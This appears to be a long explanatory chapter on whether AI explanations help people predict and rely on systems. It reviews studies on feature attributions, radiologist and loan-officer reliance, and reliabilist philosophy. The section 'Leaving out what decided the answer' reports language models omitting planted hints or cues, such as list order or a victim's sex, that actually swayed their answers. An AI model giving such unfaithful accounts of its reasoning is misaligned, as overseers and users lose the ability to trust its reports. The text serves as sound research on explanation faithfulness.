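In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations that models write about themselves with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers found the influential parts of each passage by altering pieces of it and observing how the answer changed. They then presented those parts after a fixed introduction, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

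The observer, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
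| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributed text rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words gave the observer almost no information, and adding them to a useful sentence made the sentence less useful. Rewriting the evidence in smoother prose removed most of its usefulness. A developer who judged explanations by how well they read might therefore choose one of the least informative.

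Step-by-step reasoning helped observers predict the model's answers far more than justifications written afterwards did, although the same researchers had found no such advantage in January. The two studies used different models and observers, and their changed questions also differed. A second question about the same passage may have little to do with why the model gave its first answer, but the reasoning can still help by showing how the model reads the passage. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

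Much of this help again came from information about the task rather than about Llama specifically. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points, but it also raised accuracy for the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

### When a stronger observer does worse

Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models and tried to find its cause, whereas the tasks so far all had short answers and the testers decided in advance what to change. For example, a user asked one of Google's Gemma models to explain a piece of code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. The original names caused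 most of the mistakes, although they had no effect on what the code did.

An AI agent ran thousands of such investigations. The researchers used the results to train two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour by naming its causes and the changes that would alter it. They tested the explanations by giving them to five AI observers of very different abilities, the strongest being Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each observer read the conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would greatly affect the behaviour.

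Before training, the models' explanations didn't improve any observer's predictions. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest observers' predictions worse. The trained models named specific changes very confidently and were often wrong about them. Strong observers could already predict a good deal from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation could hurt their predictions more.

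Suppose that anyone who follows the explanations predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time. An observer who would otherwise have been right 60 per cent of the time gains 10 percentage points, and one who would have been right 80 per cent of the time loses 10. The explanations would therefore appear useful in a test of only the weaker observer and harmful in a test of only the stronger one, and each result would be correct for the observer tested.

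Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. In Mayne and colleagues' task, a patient's description lists a few clearly named features, and the model has only two possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary conversations, in which many details might have affected a long reply, and deliberately picked behaviour that was hard to explain. They also included changes that had seemed promising enough for the investigating agent to test but made little difference, so an observer couldn't succeed just by picking plausible causes.

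Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a given change would alter their behaviour. They then predicted this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. A yes-or-no answer is less useful than an explanation because the user has to think of the change herself, and if she can run the model, she can try the change instead of asking.

### Leaving out what decided the answer

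An explanation can help an observer predict many of a system's outputs and still omit what decided the one it explains. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 language models multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and tested how often the models mentioned the hint. A hint might be a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B.

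When the models were told only to think step by step, their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and almost 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That percentage includes many hints that the models ignored, which an explanation need not mention. The answers that matched the wrong hint are more informative. Across all versions of the main experiment, there were 1,281 such answers, and 382 of them, or 30 per cent, did not mention the hint. In one version, the instructions told the models to report hints, and all of them did, so the 382 answers came from the other versions. The share in those versions must have been higher than 30 per cent if the models followed any hints when told to report them. These numbers are approximate because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and nobody checked the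 results by hand.

When asked directly afterwards, the models reported noticing the hint in 99.4 per cent of the ordinary trials. Mehta's conclusion that they had deliberately left it out is too strong, because language models also report hints that don't exist. When instructed to look for hints in questions that contained none, they reported one in 68 per cent of 220 trials. A "yes" to a leading question is therefore weak evidence that a model had noticed a hint earlier.

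Karvonen and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran their models with and without each planted cue and selected cases in which it made a large difference. Before training, the larger Qwen model attributed its answer to the cue in 38 per cent of the selected exam cases. When the cue was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the model almost never mentioned it, even though it had swayed the verdict.

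These results are compatible with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Suppose again that the loan program recommends refusing everyone under 21 and the officer doesn't know it. She has heard only that a debt of 10 would have been low enough. The earlier 80 applications all came from older people. The tester now adds ten from 20-year-olds who owe 10 or less and have high enough scores, and the program recommends refusing all ten.

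If the officer always answers "refuse", she gets 60 of the 90 right. With the explanation she gets 64 right, as before, so her normalised gain is still positive, at 4 ÷ 30, or about 0.13. But she now wrongly expects approval for all ten young applicants, because the explanation left out the only fact that mattered in their cases.

A small Qwen model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But when Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. An observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted the choice correctly as long as the show stayed at the top, but would have had no reason to expect the order of the list to matter.

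The study of 18 models also found that explanations misled all five observers in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. Its explanation had not mentioned the victims' sex, which was the only thing the researchers changed.

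Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so randomness may account for some of these cases. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when a sensitive feature (race, sex or age) changed. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, and weren't trying to hide a social bias.

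### Changes that nobody tries

A high score shows only that an explanation helped with the changes the tester tried. If the tester changes the applicant's debt and leaves her income at 40, an officer who relies on "a debt of 10 would have been enough" predicts the decision correctly for all eight debts from 8 to 15, and the normalised gain is 1. If the tester changes the income and leaves the debt at 12, the officer expects refusal every time. That is correct for seven of the ten incomes from 36 to 45, as many as without the explanation, so the normalised gain is 0.

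Changing one feature at a time misses the effects of combinations, and invented inputs may describe patients who couldn't exist. If a new question differs too much from the original, observers also need information that no reasonable explanation would include. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight it would give for the bill.

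Using real entries that differ in at most two features avoids much of this, but such entries mostly contain ordinary combinations of features. If a model behaves differently under a condition that affects one case in a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 1,000 changed inputs will include no such case. If the sample includes one, an explanation that causes every observer to predict it wrongly lowers average accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Mayne and colleagues accept that such an average gives too little assurance where a single failure could be serious.

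Testers can add rare cases on purpose, but an explanation that mentions only debt gives them no reason to add 20-year-olds.

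## Does being able to predict a system help people rely on it well?

A loan officer who can predict all of her program's recommendations still has to decide which ones to follow. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the program's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
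|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The officer can't use this table when she makes a decision, because she doesn't yet know whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. According to the table, the officer should have followed the program once and rejected it once, although she couldn't tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her strategy, which they consider appropriate if she follows the program whenever she can expect it to do better than she would.

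Most experimenters use the table anyway, since they know the right answers and can count how often people follow right and wrong advice. They have to count the two separately. Suppose a program is right about 75 of 100 applicants, and an officer follows it 80 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She follows 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so she gets 65 applicants right. If an explanation persuades her to follow the program 90 per cent of the time, she gets 70 right on average but catches only half as many of the program's mistakes.

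### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people rely better on a model they can predict. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with advice from a model. The simplest model used this formula:

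price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group saw the formula, and another got the same predictions without it. Two more groups had a model that used eight facts about each apartment, and again only one group saw the formula. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in what they knew about the model. A fifth group had no model.

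Participants practised on 10 apartments and saw what each had sold for. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they didn't follow the model significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

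The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Every group with a model estimated its price less accurately, on average, than people without one, and those who saw a formula did worse than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had similar results.

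Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the odd layout. Guessing the model's prediction may also have influenced people's own estimates. Someone who knew the formula would correctly guess that the model would predict a very high price, and that number could pull her own estimate upwards. People who couldn't see the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure. This mistake may have improved their own estimates.

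In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard about any model. Seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice didn't differ significantly between people with the short formula and people with the hidden eight-input model.

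The fourth experiment separated the two possible causes. The 800 participants didn't guess the model's predictions, so no earlier guess could influence them. As before, those who saw the formula did worse on apartments with odd layouts. The researchers showed some participants a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants made better estimates, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the overload account, although in practice someone would first have to work out which cases need such a message.

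The formula did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They had read it, noticed that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and chosen the unusual apartments on that basis. They had time to study the model and were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. The participants were also laypeople, and an experienced estate agent might have used the formula better.

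### Taking agreement as proof

People may also follow advice more readily because an explanation makes the system seem competent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Some people in each group also got an explanation in ordinary language.

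The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not its two assessments agreed. So agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. But when people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

Outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments is often a good sign, so the participants' reaction was understandable. Showing the separate assessments made them trust the system more without helping them find its errors. The explanations did improve accuracy, but mainly because they also increased trust, which led people to follow advice that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

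*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who felt they relied more on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more often in their decisions (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence felt they relied on the system less. These correlations can't show whether reading explanations increased people's reliance or whether people who already trusted the system were more inclined to read them.

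### Radiologists with a wrong diagnosis on the screen

Doctors know much more about their patients' illnesses than laypeople know about Manhattan apartments, so they should be better able to use an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from OpenAI's GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

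The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group shown a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group shown a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time. With a single diagnosis, the rate was 25 to 31 per cent, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. With a list, radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis at the top 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Radiologists therefore caught errors no more often with the reasoning than with a single diagnosis, and less often with the list, perhaps because seeing five possibilities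 discouraged them from thinking of a sixth.

The groups also got advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the form of the advice could have mattered most, and another analysis, which adjusted for correctness, still favoured the reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from radiologists understanding the advice better and how much came from the advice being better.

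An earlier trial tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

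According to a summary of the results by Patient Safety Learning (2023), clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline with the standard model and its explanations, but 11.3 points below it with the biased models. Explanations didn't reduce the harm from the biased models, even though this was when clinicians most needed help recognising bias.

Experience partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the first ten were always right, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

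Explanations add little even in some studies where the AI itself helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. When the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced its predictions, accuracy was 88.5 per cent, which wasn't a significant further increase.

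Studies can also make explanations look more helpful than they are by leaving out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made people trust it more would have improved their accuracy.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

Users can rely on a system well without knowing how it works, if they can learn when it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came down a factory line and an AI system labelled each one as defective or not. The player could accept the system's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned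 nothing.

If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting his answer is worth 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

In one version, Marvin made mistakes only on small circles. One player lost money on a small red circle and started pressing the button for small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to avoid those too, and made another mistake on a small red one. After about 45 rounds, she worked out that the colour didn't matter, and she made almost no mistakes from then on.

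Players earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares or small circles". They also learned better when Marvin was wrong about every object of a certain kind instead of only most of them, and they generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. That cutoff may also have removed some people who tried but never found the pattern.

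The players learned to predict Marvin's errors even though they couldn't predict his answers. The people with the apartment formula could predict the model's answers but often failed to notice its errors. This difference matters for the loan officer too. But the players got feedback after every round of the factory game, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid.

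### When an update makes the pair worse

An update to a system can invalidate what users have learned about its errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect.

The officer has learned to follow the loan program for the 900 applicants with steady incomes, of whom it judges 882 correctly, and to assess the 100 with variable incomes herself, of whom she judges 85 correctly. Together they get 967 of the 1,000 right. Suppose the bank then installs a new version that judges 855 of the applicants with steady incomes and 95 of those with variable incomes correctly, raising the program's own accuracy from 93.2 to 95 per cent.

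If nobody tells the officer about the update, she will keep overruling the program for people with variable incomes. Together they will get 855 + 85 = 940 right, 27 fewer than before. Even if she hears about the update and follows the program for everyone, they will get only 950 right. The new version makes fewer mistakes, but they are spread across both groups, whereas most of the old version's mistakes were in a group that she could recognise and judge better herself.

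Developers can check for this problem by counting how many of the cases the old version judged correctly are also judged correctly by the new one. In the example, the new version misjudges at least 27 people with steady incomes whom the old version judged correctly. Developers can also give extra weight to such cases during training, though this somewhat lowers overall accuracy. The bank would then have to decide whether it cares more about the accuracy of the program alone or of the program and the bank's officers together.

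### Are two judges better than one?

Researchers often hope that a person and a system will do better together than either would alone, a result they call complementary performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the system alone, whichever was better.

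The results behind the average differed by task. Combining people with AI brought gains on tasks where the people were better than the AI, but losses where the AI was better. A loss can happen when people overrule the AI without knowing where it goes wrong, as the loan officer did with her program. People who are better than the AI at a task can probably also tell more easily which of its suggestions to ignore.

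A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would have done without it. All three groups of radiologists who used GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 itself, but the group that saw its reasoning clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model got a median score of 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those without it got 74 per cent. That difference wasn't significant, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Language models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so there are probably more tasks now on which the AI does better alone.

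### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose a third account of why explanations often fail to help. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Suppose a program judges whether a maze has a way through. If it only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a path, she can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall.

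Fok and Weld tested this idea against published experiments with 29 combinations of a task and an explanation. In 24 of these, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the other five combinations, people could check the answer, and people and AI together did better than either alone in all five. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations let people check the answer.

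Most explanations describe how a system reached its answer, which is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A system can also give a right answer for a bad reason, so a user who rejects every answer with a bad explanation will reject some correct ones.

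The loan formula has the same limitation. An officer can use it to check the recommendation, but not whether the applicant would repay. Nobody can check that in advance, however good the explanation, because repayment depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

An explanation can be checkable without making the system predictable. The path through the maze doesn't show how the program found it, and the user may be unable to predict what the program would do with the next maze. Fok and Weld accept that even an unfaithful explanation could help someone with a single decision, as long as she can use it to check the answer. Faithful explanations may be more useful for learning what a system can do over time, or for finding its faults, as the researchers did with the apartment formula.

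A path can also let the user confirm the program's answer but not refute it. If the path crosses a wall, the user knows that the path is wrong, but there may be another way through. And if the program has to find which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three to check its answer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to confirm independently. An explanation may still help if it contains a mistake the reader can see, though a fluent argument for a wrong answer may contain none. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants treated faulty logic as a sign that a decision was unreliable. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within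 an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of laypeople reading radiology reports, some people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after reading an explanation of a wrong AI prediction.

Making people think before they accept advice can also help, as it seems to have done when participants priced the apartments before seeing the model. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures reduce overreliance but take more effort. An explanation that people can check quickly reduces the effort instead, and it can make even a very inaccurate system useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who correctly names the contents of 80 per cent of pictures on her own and then gets advice from an AI system that is right about only 10 per cent. If she can always tell when the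 system is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, which raises her expected accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent.

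## Is reliability enough to justify trusting AI advice?

Users can't check most advice before they act on it. Some philosophers hold that good evidence of reliability is enough to justify believing such advice. Others think someone must also know what the advice depends on.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because patients who took them did better. London argued that doctors should judge opaque diagnostic programs the same way, by their accuracy at a particular task.

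He also warned that a convincing explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, but a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

London's comparison works best for programs that researchers have tested as they test drugs. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, and the Swedish mammography trial measured what happened to women screened with the program. Most tests of accuracy only compare a program's outputs with old records, and the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death did well on such a test. The comparison is also weaker because developers update their programs, while aspirin stays the same.

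### Computational reliabilism

Under Durán's general theory of computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, which requires people to have designed, coded and maintained it in line with what he calls reliability indicators.

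Durán compares these indicators to the reasons for trusting a microscope. Its makers applied the laws of optics, the biologist who uses it knows what she is looking for, and her colleagues can dispute what she claims to have seen. He sorts the indicators for algorithms into three types.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Handling of data, testing, error rates, and the past successes and failures of a method | Poor testing and cryptic error messages counted against Therac-25, a machine whose software gave patients radiation overdoses |
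| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and the use of accepted concepts and theories in the algorithm | BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, links diseases, genes and drugs through known biological relationships |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate and further testing by the people who must accept or reject the outputs | Scientists disputed whether a drug that BenevolentAI had suggested was safe for every patient |

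With BenevolentAI, researchers identified baricitinib, an arthritis medicine, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Another scientist warned that it might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and work on the drug continued. Durán concludes that neither good technical performance nor sound biology was enough without this debate.

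His theory therefore demands much more than a high success rate. But he doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, and he accepts that they can be hard to measure and may change over time. Two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether the same program is reliable enough.

The theory probably also needs transparency, because someone has to know what an algorithm uses to tell whether it uses accepted biology. Durán trusts BenevolentAI more than an imaginary version that only finds patterns in data, partly because the real one contains a graph of known biological relationships. Earlier in the chapter, he describes that graph as a way of making the system transparent. A doctor who prescribes the drug doesn't need to have seen the graph, but the people who vouch for the system need to know what is in it.

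### Can an explanation be as opaque as the program?

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine and argue that transparency can't provide trust by itself. Suppose a program diagnoses skin cancer, and a second program explains its diagnoses by the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor needs some reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. The second program might leave out an important variable or be biased. An explanation of the explanation would raise the same problem.

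This is a good objection to software that produces plausible explanations nobody has tested. It doesn't apply to a short points score, which a doctor can read directly. It also doesn't apply if she darkens the mole in the picture, reruns the program and gets a different diagnosis, because she has seen the output change and doesn't need a second program to tell her.

Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they later add transparency to their list of reliability indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. They leave for another occasion how it fits together with the other indicators. If transparency is necessary, they disagree with its defenders much less than it first appears.

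### People are opaque too

Patients routinely follow the advice of doctors whose thinking they can't inspect. Durán and Jongsma draw on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people can't effectively inspect human decisions and that medical AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard of transparency than doctors. When a doctor explains a diagnosis afterwards, others generally accept the explanation, although they can't directly confirm that it describes what went on in her head. Doctors also take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

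The comparison is fair as far as inner workings go, but transparency in the sense used here requires less than understanding them. A patient can ask a surgeon whether she would still recommend the operation if he were ten years older, and whether his diabetes made any difference. Her answers may be wrong, but he can compare them with what another surgeon says or with what she does in other cases. Similarly, a doctor who can't explain the physics of an MRI scanner may still know that movement blurs the image and metal distorts it, and so can anticipate some of the ways the scan would change.

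People also rely on experts because of their qualifications, which are rather like Durán's indicators. But qualifications can be false. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very probably trusted her because they didn't know she had none.

A reliabilist can say that a patient's belief based on a doctor's advice was unjustified if the doctor was unreliable, however sensible it seemed to the patient. But then people can't always tell whether their own beliefs are justified. Similarly, a doctor using an opaque program may have read that it was carefully tested, but if the developers ran the tests badly, her belief in the output is unjustified and she has no way of noticing. Philosophers who object to reliabilism because of cases such as Norman and Truetemp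 have a similar worry.

### When conditions change

Critics of trusting AI on reliability alone point out that a success rate comes from past conditions. Durán agrees that reliability can be local, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had apparently done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment.

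*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) proposes attaching conditions to claims of reliability. For example, a face recognition program might be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people in surgical masks. Users who knew this could stop relying on it for people in masks when masks became common, and keep relying on it for everyone else.

This answers the criticism if people know which conditions matter. Durán himself points out that a program that identifies people by the curve of the mouth will probably fail if they wear masks. He can predict this without testing the program on masked faces because he knows what it relies on. Similarly, an officer who knew that the loan program counted only recorded debt could see the problem with instalment plans.

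### Rare mistakes that matter

Creel argues that people may be unable to detect errors in a process they can't access, as when cosmic rays corrupt a telescope's data but leave the code intact. Humphreys raises a related problem for reliabilism. Suppose a program that matches faces for the police has always identified the right suspect, and then it picks out an innocent man. One mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this serious can be enough to stop people from treating the program as a source of knowledge.

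Durán considers this a compelling challenge. His reply depends on whether the error is random or systematic. If a passing hardware fault caused it, the program may still be reliable. To find out, users should run it again under similar conditions. Suppose that random faults produce this mistake once in 10,000 runs. If an independent second run produces it again, the cause is probably a problem with the program or its data, since chance is a very poor explanation.

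But users will rerun the program only if they suspect a mistake. A wrong match looks just like a right one, and most users won't repeat a calculation that seems to have worked. They also can't find the cause of a systematic error by rerunning the program.

Durán discusses NarxCare, American software that helps doctors judge whether a patient is misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name, and it would have flagged her again on another run. Durán says that the people who judged the software reliable had left out an indicator to distinguish a patient's own drugs from others under her name. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it comes after the error. If her doctor had known that the score counted every prescription in her name, he could have asked her about them, and she could have told him about the pets.

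Sometimes people can find an error in time only by examining the code. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came partly from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but on the new rocket the number for horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have caught the fault. He counts such checks among the indicators of reliability. They also show how a program behaves with inputs it has never received, so the reliabilist and the defender of transparency would both recommend them here.

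### Believing a prediction and acting on it

A success rate describes a group, even though a decision often concerns one person. Suppose that 95 of every 100 applicants a bank refuses would have defaulted. The other five would have repaid, but the 95 per cent figure contains nothing about their own cases that they could dispute. CK, the Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract, needed to know what had counted against her. A court finding that the agency was usually right about other people would hardly have helped her.

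Durán and Jongsma reply that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not in acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, so explaining the algorithm wouldn't settle their disagreement, and they would have to discuss the treatment itself.

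This argument is convincing about many of the reasons patients and their families want. A doctor can explain the dangers of waiting without knowing how the program works. Durán and Jongsma also suggest that programs rank several suitable treatments, so that a patient who cares more about avoiding pain than living longer can choose accordingly.

However, we can't always separate believing a prediction from understanding its source. If the baby's risk score rose because of a fast heartbeat, and a nurse had just taken blood from his heel, the doctor might sensibly wait ten minutes and measure again. She can't take the cause into account if she sees only the score. And if a company refuses customers automatically, nobody adds any reasons of their own, so the distinction between belief and action offers little to the person turned away.

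### Did the network recognise criminals?

Durán uses Wu and Zhang's network, which was meant to tell criminals from other people by their faces, to argue that transparency can support beliefs that nobody should hold. He says that Wu and Zhang justified its outputs by its high predictive accuracy, which he treats as evidence from within the algorithm. Justifying an output by the same functions that produced it is circular, so transparency doesn't help. By contrast, the network fails under computational reliabilism because it had no connection with what scientists know about crime.

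Counting accuracy as a form of transparency is odd, because anyone can calculate it without knowing what the outputs depend on. Durán himself lists accuracy as an indicator of technical performance, so his example is better evidence against relying on a success rate than against transparency.

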